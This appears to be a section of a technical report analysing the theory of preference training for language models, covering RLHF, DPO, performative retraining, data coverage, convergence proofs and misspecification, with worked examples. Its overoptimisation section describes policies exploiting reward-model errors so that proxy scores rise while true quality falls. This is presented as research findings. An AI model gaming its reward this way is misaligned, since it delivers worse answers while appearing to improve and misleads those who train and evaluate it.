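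In practice, overfitting does appear about when one would fear, but it doesn't always hurt. InstructGPT's supervised models began to overfit after one pass over the data, as measured by loss on held-out demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues trained for sixteen passes anyway, because both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. For the reward model, however, a single pass over shuffled comparisons caused harmful overfitting. A bound on held-out loss would have given useful warning of this, but it would have been a poor guide to when to stop supervised training, because people judged the supervised model by the answers it wrote, not by the probability it assigned to the demonstrations.

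## Training data that changes with the model

Reinforcement learning violates the assumption that the training data is fixed, because the model generates its own training examples. RLHF adds a second difficulty, since the developer fits the reward model to responses from an earlier policy, and the policy then shifts toward kinds of responses on which no one has checked the reward model's scores.

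### Fresh, stale and offline samples

Suppose for now that the reward $r$ is fixed and correct. For a prompt $x$ the expected reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

If the model samples responses from its current weights just before each step, the average of this product over the batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $J$. These samples are called on-policy data. Their distribution changes as the weights change, but $J$ remains the same function of $\theta$, so proofs that need only unbiased gradients of a fixed objective still apply. Proofs that need $J$ to be concave (or the loss $-J$ to be convex) do not, because $J$ can be non-concave even when the policy is log-linear. For example, with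 a single weight and two responses worth 1 and 0, $J$ is the S-shaped curve $\sigma(\theta)$.

Generating text is slow, so developers often take several training steps on one batch of responses. From the second step onwards, the responses are stale because they come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Multiplying each response's contribution by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ makes the average correct again, but this ratio can be very large because it is the product of the ratios for the response's tokens. If training has made each of 500 tokens 1% more probable, the response's contribution is multiplied by $1.01^{500}\approx145$.

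As a rough model, suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Then 4,096 stale responses of 500 tokens each carry about as much information as 1,170 fresh ones if $s=0.05$, and as 28 fresh ones if $s=0.1$. Developers usually cap the ratio, which reduces the noise but makes the gradient biased again.

In the reasoning stage of Amazon's run, the optimiser took two steps on each batch of 4,096 responses at a tiny learning rate. The second step therefore used responses from a model only one small update older, which is probably harmless. At the other extreme, outside models generated Ai2's DPO pairs before training began. Such data are offline, and reweighting cannot add responses that they lack.

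### When retraining settles down

The objective also changes if a developer refits the reward model on new comparisons during training, or if users adjust their prompts in response to the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such feedback. In its standard example, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

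In their framework, deploying a model with weights $\theta$ produces data from a distribution $D(\theta)$. The performative risk is the loss of a model on the data that it brings about itself, $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$. Developers usually don't minimise this directly. They collect data under the current model, fit a new model to those data, deploy it, and repeat:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

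A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged.

For data with mean $1+\varepsilon\theta$ and the loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, the best fit is the mean, so retraining gives $\theta_{t+1}=1+\varepsilon\theta_t$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a start at 0, the weight goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and converges to 2. With $\varepsilon=1.2$ and the same start, it goes through 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and grows without limit. The second case also has a stable point, at $-5$, where retraining would leave the weight unchanged, but each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.2.

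The general theorem needs three conditions:

- The data are $\varepsilon$-sensitive: a change of size $\Delta$ in the weights moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$ in earth mover's distance, the least average distance one must carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is smooth: its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the change in the data or in the weights.
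- The loss is strongly convex: it curves upwards by at least $\mu>0$ everywhere.

The proof bounds the effect of a change in the weights on the next round of retraining. If the weights change by $\Delta$, the sensitivity and smoothness assumptions imply that the expected gradient changes by at most $\varepsilon M\Delta$. Because the curvature is at least $\mu$, the minimum moves by at most $\varepsilon M\Delta/\mu$. So if $\varepsilon<\mu/M$, each round shrinks the distance between any two starting points, and the weights converge to a single stable point. In the example, $\mu=M=1$, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$.

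The theorem requires strong convexity, whereas the classic proof for gradient descent needs only ordinary convexity. Perdomo and colleagues show why with the loss $y\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and deployment makes $y$ equal to $\varepsilon\theta$. If $\theta$ is positive then so is $y$, and the best response is $\theta=-1$. That makes $y$ negative, and the best response becomes $\theta=1$. Retraining flips between the two ends forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. A quadratic penalty on the weights can help when a loss is convex but not strongly convex, and Perdomo and colleagues use one for that purpose. But a deep network's loss isn't convex, so neither the theorem nor this use of the penalty covers it.

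The finite-sample version is even weaker for language, because the sample size it requires grows like $(1/\varepsilon\delta)^m$, where $\delta$ is the desired accuracy and $m$ is the dimension of a data point. Halving $\delta$ therefore multiplies the required sample size by $2^m$.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good result. Perdomo and colleagues consider a coin with probability $\tfrac12+(a+\varepsilon\theta)x$ of heads, where the known feature $x$ is 1 or $-1$, and a forecast of $\tfrac12+\theta x$. With $a=\varepsilon=0.2$, retraining stops at $\theta=0.25$, where the forecast is exactly right. The performative risk is lowest at $\theta=0.33$, where the forecast is too extreme but makes the coin itself more predictable. Under further conditions on the loss, these two solutions must be close to each other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that without those conditions, there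 is a family of problems in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest performative risk when $\varepsilon$ is between $\mu/2M$ and $\mu/M$.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) relaxes the sensitivity condition by retraining on datasets from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, and proves convergence for a broader class of problems. With $\varepsilon=-1.2$, for example, plain retraining overshoots further each round, but retraining on an equal mix of the last two datasets makes the weight converge to 0.45. With $\varepsilon=+1.2$, the weight still diverges under the same mix, because old data dampen overshooting but don't stop each change from causing a larger one in the same direction.

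Including data that the model doesn't influence helps in both cases. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), a share $\alpha$ of such data multiplies the factor $\varepsilon M/\mu$ by $1-\alpha$. If a third of the data in the diverging example came from a fixed source, the factor would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 and retraining would converge. But if the outside source drifts, the stable point moves with it. Strong convexity is still required, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives no guarantee for retraining when any of the three conditions fails. For reinforcement learning on deep networks, AISI says it knows of no earlier work on how the policy and data evolve together.

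### Coverage

A guarantee for offline data has to carry an error measured on the training responses over to the responses of the new policy. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution that produced the training responses. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

If $e(x,y)$ is the reward model's error on a response, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[e^2\big]}$$

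The first factor measures how far the policy has moved from the data. More comparisons generally reduce the second factor. If the policy can give a response that the data source never gives, $C$ is infinite and the inequality holds trivially.

Suppose the reference policy, which also generated the data, gives a certain kind of response with probability one in a million. A dataset of 100,000 pairs holds 200,000 responses, so it contains 0.2 such responses on average and has an 82% chance of containing none. If a trained policy gives this kind of response half the time, then $C$ is 500,000, and a reward model with a typical error of 0.01 on the training distribution could have an average error of up to 7 on the trained policy's responses.

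With $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty doesn't rule out such a policy. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. An advantage of 1.38 in reward therefore multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn a one-in-a-million response into about half of all answers. If that advantage is a reward model error, the dataset most likely had no example that could have corrected it.

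Coverage matters even more for DPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses coverage to analyse preference fine-tuning. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 49.5% each and response C 1%, and annotators compare only A with B. A policy with probabilities 67%, 33% and 0% and a policy with 2%, 1% and 97% have the same DPO loss, because both make A twice as probable as B and the loss contains no term for C. RLHF penalises the second policy more for moving away from the reference, because it computes the KL penalty on the model's own responses. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.43 for the second policy and 0.007 for the first.

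An offline guarantee for DPO needs data on every response that any representable policy might favour, whereas a guarantee for RLHF needs to cover only the policies that the penalty allows. However, new responses improve the reward model's coverage of preferences only if someone labels them. Scoring them with the old reward model adds no information about what people prefer.

Even with new labels, a policy that gives a response one time in a million needs about a million attempts to find it. To address this, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, add exploration bonuses that steer the model towards prompts and responses the data haven't covered. They aim to maximise helpfulness while keeping expected harmfulness below a limit. Their guarantee depends on coverage when the data are offline, but not when they use bonuses and collect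 new comparisons. However, the model then has to produce unfamiliar responses on purpose, and someone has to judge them.

### Overoptimised reward models

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy exploits errors in its reward model, so that the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. This is hard to measure with human judges because they would have to rate new responses throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The paper used the gold model to label comparisons, trained a proxy reward model on those labels, and trained the policy against the proxy. It could then compare the proxy and gold scores at every stage.

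The experiments used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Then

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. The curve rises, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and is back at zero when $d$ is $e\approx2.7$ times as large. So whatever the constants, if the curve holds that far, a policy loses its entire gain in true reward by the time its KL divergence is about 7.4 times the value at the peak. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, for example, the best point is at a divergence of 7.4 and the gain is gone at 55.

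Larger policies started out better and gained less from training, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was very similar for small and large policies, as was the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. Reinforcement learning reached a higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation, and also for the same amount of overoptimisation, so a given divergence does not imply the same degree of overoptimisation under both methods.

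In these runs, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. A developer could apparently have done as well by stopping earlier. This is awkward for theory because the penalty gives the RLHF objective the closed-form solution from which DPO is derived, so the mathematics may depend on it much more than the result of training does. The finding also makes Amazon's and Ai2's decisions to drop the penalty from their reasoning runs less reckless, although much of their reward came from automatic checkers rather than a learned model of preferences.

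DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO-like methods, using GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better instead of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

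Neither experiment measured human preferences directly, and both used models far weaker than today's, so the constants may not carry over. The evidence for the rise and fall is stronger, because it appeared with two kinds of judge and in methods with and without a reward model.

### Online and offline training compared

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that online methods clearly beat offline ones in initial experiments. In later ablations, which changed one suspected cause at a time, neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the difference by itself. Even an offline dataset with broad coverage may therefore do worse than fresh samples.

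They also found that policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses was preferred, but wrote worse responses. One possible explanation is that the DPO loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely and some third response becomes more likely. A model that trains on its own samples generates that third response and gets a score for it. Another proposed explanation is that judging answers takes a simpler function than writing them. That depends on what the network can represent, so it falls under the assumption in the next section.

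These findings are evidence against using coverage bounds to predict the size of the online advantage. The bounds may still be correct for the worst case, meaning the least favourable reward consistent with the data, but an experiment uses only one particular reward.

AISI points out that online training bounds only the average regret (the shortfall from the best policy), so single errors can still occur. A model that errs once in 10,000 responses will make about 100 errors in a million, and the bound allows all of them to fall on the most dangerous requests. This limits how much continued training during deployment can strengthen a safety case for debate.

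### Convergence proofs for online alignment

Proofs about online preference training have to deal with data, preferences and policy that all depend on one another. *SAIL* (2024), short for self-improving alignment, starts from a two-level problem, in which one fits a reward to comparisons of the current policy's responses while the policy is itself the best one for that reward. Using the formula behind DPO, it reduces this to a single objective:

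$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the DPO objective, except that the current policy generates both responses. *SAIL* claimed provable guarantees, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, argue that a formal convergence analysis was missing, and supply one for a modified version. Their version, SAIL-RevKL, adds a reverse KL penalty, $-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to responses that are likely under the reference policy.

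The proof covers log-linear policies with features of length at most 1. After every step, the algorithm projects the weights back into a ball of radius $B$ around their starting point. The proof also assumes that moving the weights in any direction changes the policy by at least some minimum amount. An output layer violates this condition, because adding the same vector to every token's row leaves all probabilities unchanged. This is harmless because the gradient has no component in those directions.

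Under these assumptions, Wu and colleagues show that the original SAIL objective is strongly concave, meaning dome-shaped with a minimum curvature, if $\beta B<0.174$. The reward gap that the policy implies between two responses is at most $2\beta B$, so under this condition it stays below 0.348, which corresponds to a preference of 58.6% to 41.4%. If annotators prefer one response more strongly than that, the proof doesn't cover the policy that matches their preferences.

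The reverse KL penalty adds curvature, which enlarges the region, but the required weight $\lambda$ grows quickly as preferences get stronger. By the theorem's formula, $\lambda$ must exceed about 4.4 to cover a preference of 73%, and about 20.5 to cover one of 88%. The largest weight in the last-layer experiments, the only ones that match the theory's type of policy, was 0.1, which raises the limit on $\beta B$ only from 0.174 to 0.184. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the objective may well be better behaved than the theorem guarantees.

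A penalty large enough for the theorem would also change the answer. Take a prompt with two possible responses, equally probable under the reference policy, of which annotators prefer the first 73% of the time, and let $\beta=0.1$. The maximum of each objective can be calculated:

| Objective | Probability of the better response at the maximum |
|---|---|
| RLHF with the usual KL penalty | 99.995% |
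| SAIL | 81% |
| SAIL-RevKL, $\lambda=0.1$ | 60% |
| SAIL-RevKL, $\lambda=4.4$ | 50.3% |

Even without the extra penalty, SAIL's maximum is far from that of RLHF. The reason is the one that made the optimal coin forecast too extreme. The policy can raise its objective by changing which pairs it generates. Two copies of the same response tell it nothing and cost $\log 2$, whereas a pair with one good and one bad response is easy to rank. It therefore pays to go on writing the bad response. (With long responses exact copies are rare, but the incentive to generate pairs that are easy to rank remains.)

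The algorithm as printed has a different effect. The full gradient of $J$ has two terms, the first for the change in the loss on each pair and the second for the change in the probability of generating that pair. Wu and colleagues include both in their proof, but their algorithm leaves out the second because it takes the gradient of the batch loss with the sampled responses held fixed. This biases its gradients, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. In the example with two responses, the plain algorithm without the second term moves toward 99.995%, the RLHF optimum, because it amounts to repeated retraining. The same policy fits the annotators' choices best whatever mix of pairs the policy generates, so the changes in the data don't alter the optimum. This holds only if the policy can match those choices exactly.

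The convergence rate has problems too. For the objective value, the printed bound multiplies the remaining error at each step by a factor that includes $M/\mu$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. This factor can be below 1 only if the ratio is under 1.62, so the objective would have to be shaped like an almost perfectly round dome. The flaw looks repairable. The proof also bounds the distance to the maximum, and converting that distance into objective value only once, at the end, avoids multiplying by $M/\mu$ at every step, provided the learning rate is small enough and the maximum lies inside the ball. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the value of $M$ they can derive is too large for a meaningful rate, and they assume a smaller one.

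The theorem also requires the annotators' preferences to be independent of the weights. This excludes the self-improvement mode that SAIL is named for, in which the model judges its own responses after training on only an initial offline dataset. Wu and colleagues' language-model experiments meet the requirement because they used fixed, published reward models.

For general differentiable policies, including deep networks, they prove a weaker result for the original SAIL objective. If the objective is smooth and the gradients are unbiased, training reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero (subject to the limits of the ball), but that point need not be a maximum.

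People use variants without the global guarantee, even in the paper that proves it. Its main experiments trained LoRA matrices throughout the network, a setup that Wu and colleagues say the theory doesn't cover. Amazon's and Ai2's reinforcement learning stages used other objectives. The penalty does seem to help in practice. With LoRA on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's preferred answer in 34% of cases, against 23% for plain SAIL and 22% for DPO. When only the last layer was trainable, the win rates were 13%, 5% and 0%. On the smaller Phi-3, wins in the last-layer test rose from 16% to 23%, but losses also rose, from 40% to 43%. The penalty weight that gave the best last-layer results for Llama and Phi-3 was 0.1, which is more than forty times too small for the theorem to cover a 73% preference, so something other than the proven global concavity probably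 accounts for the improvement.

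## Enough capacity to represent the best policy

If some setting of the weights reproduces the annotators' preferences exactly, and the comparisons link all the responses, then with enough data it hardly matters which pairs the developer chose. Many proofs assume that such a setting exists. People often put the assumption loosely, by saying that the network has sufficient capacity, which can mean at least four things:

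- A tabular policy has a free probability for every response to every prompt, so it can represent any policy at all.
- Exact realisability means that some setting of the weights represents one particular target exactly, such as the true reward or the best policy for that reward. Its failure is called misspecification.
- Approximate realisability allows an error of at most $\varepsilon$, in some stated measure of distance.
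- Fitting the training set means that some setting of the weights makes the training loss very small. It concerns only the examples in the dataset.

No language model is tabular, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{2500}$ possible responses of 500 tokens, and a network with a trillion weights has only $10^{12}$ numbers to adjust. Realisability is a much weaker assumption, since it only requires the network to represent one target function, but whether it holds depends on the target as well as the network. Realisability also doesn't imply a perfect fit to the labels. If annotators prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, a policy that represents their preferences exactly disagrees with 27% of the labels.

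### The closed-form solution

The proof that DPO recovers the optimum of the RLHF objective starts from a formula for the best policy. Take a single prompt and define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this for the reward in the RLHF objective, the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

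$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

This holds for every policy $\pi$. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So the best policy is $\pi^*$.

That last step needs a tabular policy, which can equal $\pi^*$ on every prompt, whatever the reward is. A network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, in which case the objective is highest at the representable policy with the smallest divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, averaged over prompts. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as this kind of projection onto the policies that the network can represent.

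Rafailov and colleagues put the expression for $r$ into the Bradley-Terry model. The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both responses, so it drops out:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

This is still exact for every reward and assumes nothing about the network. DPO then replaces $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and maximises the likelihood of the labels. If $\pi^*$ is realisable, the maximum is at $\pi^*$, given enough suitable comparisons. If it isn't, RLHF and DPO approximate it using different criteria. RLHF minimises a divergence averaged over responses sampled from the policy, while DPO minimises errors in the preference probabilities for the pairs that annotators compared.

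### Three responses and one weight

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO's standard implies. Let $n_{y,y'}$ be the number of times annotators compared $y$ with $y'$, let $p^*_{y,y'}$ be the true probability that they prefer $y$, and let $p^\theta_{y,y'}$ be the probability that the policy implies. With unlimited data, DPO finds the weights that minimise

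$$\sum_{y,y'}n_{y,y'}\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*_{y,y'}\,\|\,p^\theta_{y,y'}\big)$$

where the $n_{y,y'}$ now serve as relative frequencies. If the policy can match every pair, the sum is zero there and the frequencies are irrelevant. If it can't, DPO sacrifices accuracy on rare pairs for accuracy on common ones.

The example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single weight $\theta$, and the responses' scores before the softmax are $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where all three responses are equally likely and the expected reward is 1. The policy's implied reward for response 1 is higher than for response 3 by $\beta\theta$ and higher than for response 2 by $2\beta\theta$. The true gaps are 1 and $-1$, so no $\theta$ gets both right.

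Let $\beta=10$, and suppose that nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. DPO then matches the gap of 1 between them by setting $\theta=0.1$. The probabilities of the three responses become 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. Response 2, the best one, becomes less likely, and the expected reward falls to 0.968. RLHF with the correct rewards and the same class of policies sets $\theta\approx-0.053$ and raises the expected reward to 1.018. (A first-order approximation gives $\theta=-0.05$ and 1.017.) RLHF can't do worse than the starting policy here, because it can choose that policy, which has no KL penalty.

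Gopalan and colleagues prove their general results for large $\beta$, when the policy stays near its starting point. In this example the implied gaps are exactly proportional to $\theta$, so one can also calculate what happens at $\beta=0.1$:

| Method | $\theta$ at $\beta=10$ | Expected reward | $\theta$ at $\beta=0.1$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.968 | 10 | 1.000 |
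| DPO, equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.043 | 1.014 | −4.3 | 1.972 |
| RLHF, same one-weight policy | −0.053 | 1.018 | −20 | 2.000 |
| RLHF, tabular policy | – | 1.067 | – | 2.000 |

With the smaller penalty, DPO on the lopsided data makes the model give response 1 almost every time, and the model gets only half the achievable reward.

If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the total. The failure would disappear if the compared responses were sampled from the uniform starting policy, because all three pairs would then be equally common. But developers often get their pairs elsewhere, as Ai2 did when it paired a strong model's answers with a weak model's. Poor coverage alone doesn't explain the failure, because DPO still moves in the wrong direction at a share of 70%, when response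 2 makes up 15% of the responses in the data.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that many different rewards lead RLHF to the same restricted policy. In the example, the optimal $\theta$ is approximately $(r_1-r_2)/2\beta$, so adding the same amount to $r_1$ and $r_2$ doesn't change it. AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of every response in the dataset, and allows only combinations of offsets that leave the RLHF optimum unchanged to first order.

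Here that means responses 1 and 2 have the same offset and response 3 can have any offset. If $\beta\theta=-0.5$, responses 1 and 2 have an offset of 1.5, and response 3 has none, the implied rewards are 1, 2 and 0, which are the correct values. At $\beta=10$ this gives $\theta=-0.05$ and an expected reward of 1.017 for any mix of pairs that links all three responses.

In the language-model experiments, AuxDPO did considerably better than DPO. Before preference training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. But on a smaller Llama model, IPO, another variant of DPO, beat AuxDPO in one of the tests.

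It is less clear that AuxDPO won for the reason the theory gives. On the training data, the constraint requires the sum of the responses' gradients, weighted by the offsets, to be zero. A network has far more parameters than there are training responses, so these gradients are probably linearly independent, in which case the constraint holds exactly only if every offset is zero. Gopalan and colleagues enforce it approximately, one batch at a time, and take steps to stop the offsets from vanishing. Having an adjustable offset for every response might help in other ways, for instance by compensating for mislabelled pairs.

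### When RLHF and DPO agree

RLHF does better in the three-response example only because its reward model can express rewards that the policy can't. Suppose the reward model were also limited to rewards of the form $(a,-a,0)$. It would learn $a=1$ from comparisons of responses 1 and 3. The best policy for that reward has $\theta=0.1$, which is the policy DPO finds.

Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, fitting a reward model and then finding the best policy for it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. This is because the reward model with the highest likelihood is also the implied reward of some representable policy, and that policy is the best one for it. The result holds for any dataset, however small or skewed, but it assumes perfect optimisation. It doesn't establish whether the resulting policy is good. Their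 version with a reference policy needs an extra realisability assumption, because they define the implied reward without subtracting the reference policy's log-probability.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, subtract it and don't need that assumption. They also compare the methods when the reward model and the policy have different limits, again with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

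| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express $\pi^*$ | Both methods find $\pi^*$ | DPO finds $\pi^*$; RLHF may not |
| Policy cannot express $\pi^*$ | RLHF finds the best representable policy; DPO may not | Either can be better |

In the lower-left case, collecting fresh comparisons during DPO doesn't always close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to make DPO's objective resemble RLHF's. In the lower-right case, if both models can express the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and DPO with fresh comparisons can outperform both.

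Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million weights, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks (the repeated layers of a transformer), and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better with a weak policy and a perfect reward model, while DPO with fresh comparisons did better with a strong policy and a weak reward model. But freezing layers can also make training harder in other ways, so the experiments don't show that representation alone caused the differences.

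A company's training run is hard to place in the table. InstructGPT had a reward model with 6 billion weights and a policy with 175 billion, but the reward model wasn't necessarily the weaker part, because the policy may have a harder function to represent.

### Simple rewards and complicated policies

A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy generates the first token before the rest exists, so the best policy's probabilities for that token must account for what is likely to follow. Suppose a response can open with token A or token B, and the reference policy uses them equally often. It writes a good ending 10% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. The reward is 1 for a good ending and 0 for a bad one, regardless of the first token. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy opens with B about five times as often as with A. The policy therefore has to encode how the reference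 policy tends to continue from each opening, while the reward model only has to recognise a good ending. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size.

Swamy and colleagues offer a related explanation for why online training usually beats offline DPO. They argue that for many tasks the reward model (the "verifier") is a simpler function than the policy (the "generator"). They also assume that networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they have the capacity for complicated ones. Fitting a reward model first therefore restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

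*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this on summarisation with Pythia, a family of open language models. The reward model and the policy had the same architecture, apart from one extra output layer, and the same starting point and human comparisons, so the paper's theorem predicts a tie between offline and online training. In the online runs, which used no new human judgements, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. A later draft reports that GPT-4o preferred the 1.4-billion-weight model's summary to a human's in 49.7% of cases after one pass of DPO, 52.2% after a second pass, and 59.3% when a round of online training replaced the second pass.

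Further experiments tested other possible causes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online round hardly helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. Using a much smaller reward model to pick the best of several summaries worked nearly as well as using one the size of the policy, which supports the idea that judging summaries is simple.

Their hypothesis implies that the advantage should vanish on tasks where generating is no harder than verifying, and they tried two. For two-word summaries, the online round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was word overlap with a hidden human summary, the online round changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352. Both results agree with the hypothesis, but they have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so offline data cover them better. And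 a reward model has no access to the wording of a hidden summary, so its rankings may have been poor.

If verifiers are merely quicker to learn, offline DPO should catch up given unlimited comparisons. Under misspecification, it would stay behind because the policy can't represent the answer. Swamy and colleagues found a steady gap of 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of data, but they never came near unlimited data, so the result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

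Shi and colleagues prove that the difference in learning speed can exist even without misspecification. In their construction, responses have two tokens and the true reward depends mainly on $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model's average squared error can therefore shrink like $(k\log d)/n$. DPO's error can't shrink faster than $d/n$, because its implied reward also depends on what the reference policy will do next, and so on all the features. They cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in a real reward model. With 4,096 features, that would make the reward model's error smaller than DPO's by a factor of less than three, ignoring constants. Achieving the $(k\log d)/n$ rate may also require an impractical search over sets of features. For the practical method, they prove only a bound of $\sqrt{(k\log d)/n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes for which their lower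 bound on DPO's error holds.

### A condition on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also depends on the reference policy. They say that it holds if and only if, for every pair in the data,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}>-\frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

By the closed-form solution, $\pi^*$ gives the preferred response the higher probability exactly when this condition holds. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 99%, the reward gap is 1, and $\beta=1$. Then the condition fails, and RLHF raises the preferred response's probability only to 2.7%.

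But DPO also gives 2.7% if it has enough comparisons of the pair to learn that annotators prefer the first response 73% of the time. The substitution behind DPO is an algebraic identity that holds whichever response $\pi^*$ ranks first. So a tabular policy has the same optimum under both methods whether or not the condition holds, and the condition determines only whether that optimum favours the better response. In this example, setting $\beta=0.1$ would raise the preferred response's probability to 99.6%. Yang and colleagues' "if and only if" is too strong, but their warning is still useful to someone who expects a falling DPO loss to mean that the model prefers good answers.

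Yang and colleagues propose adding constraints that push the policy to rank preferred responses first. They prove that one constrained version of DPO is approximately equivalent to constrained RLHF under weaker assumptions than usual:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- For every pair in the dataset, the best representable policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the target log-probability ratio.
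- The comparisons are i.i.d., and the estimated preference probabilities approach the true ones as their number $N$ grows.
- The trained policy is close to the best representable one in mean squared error over the dataset.

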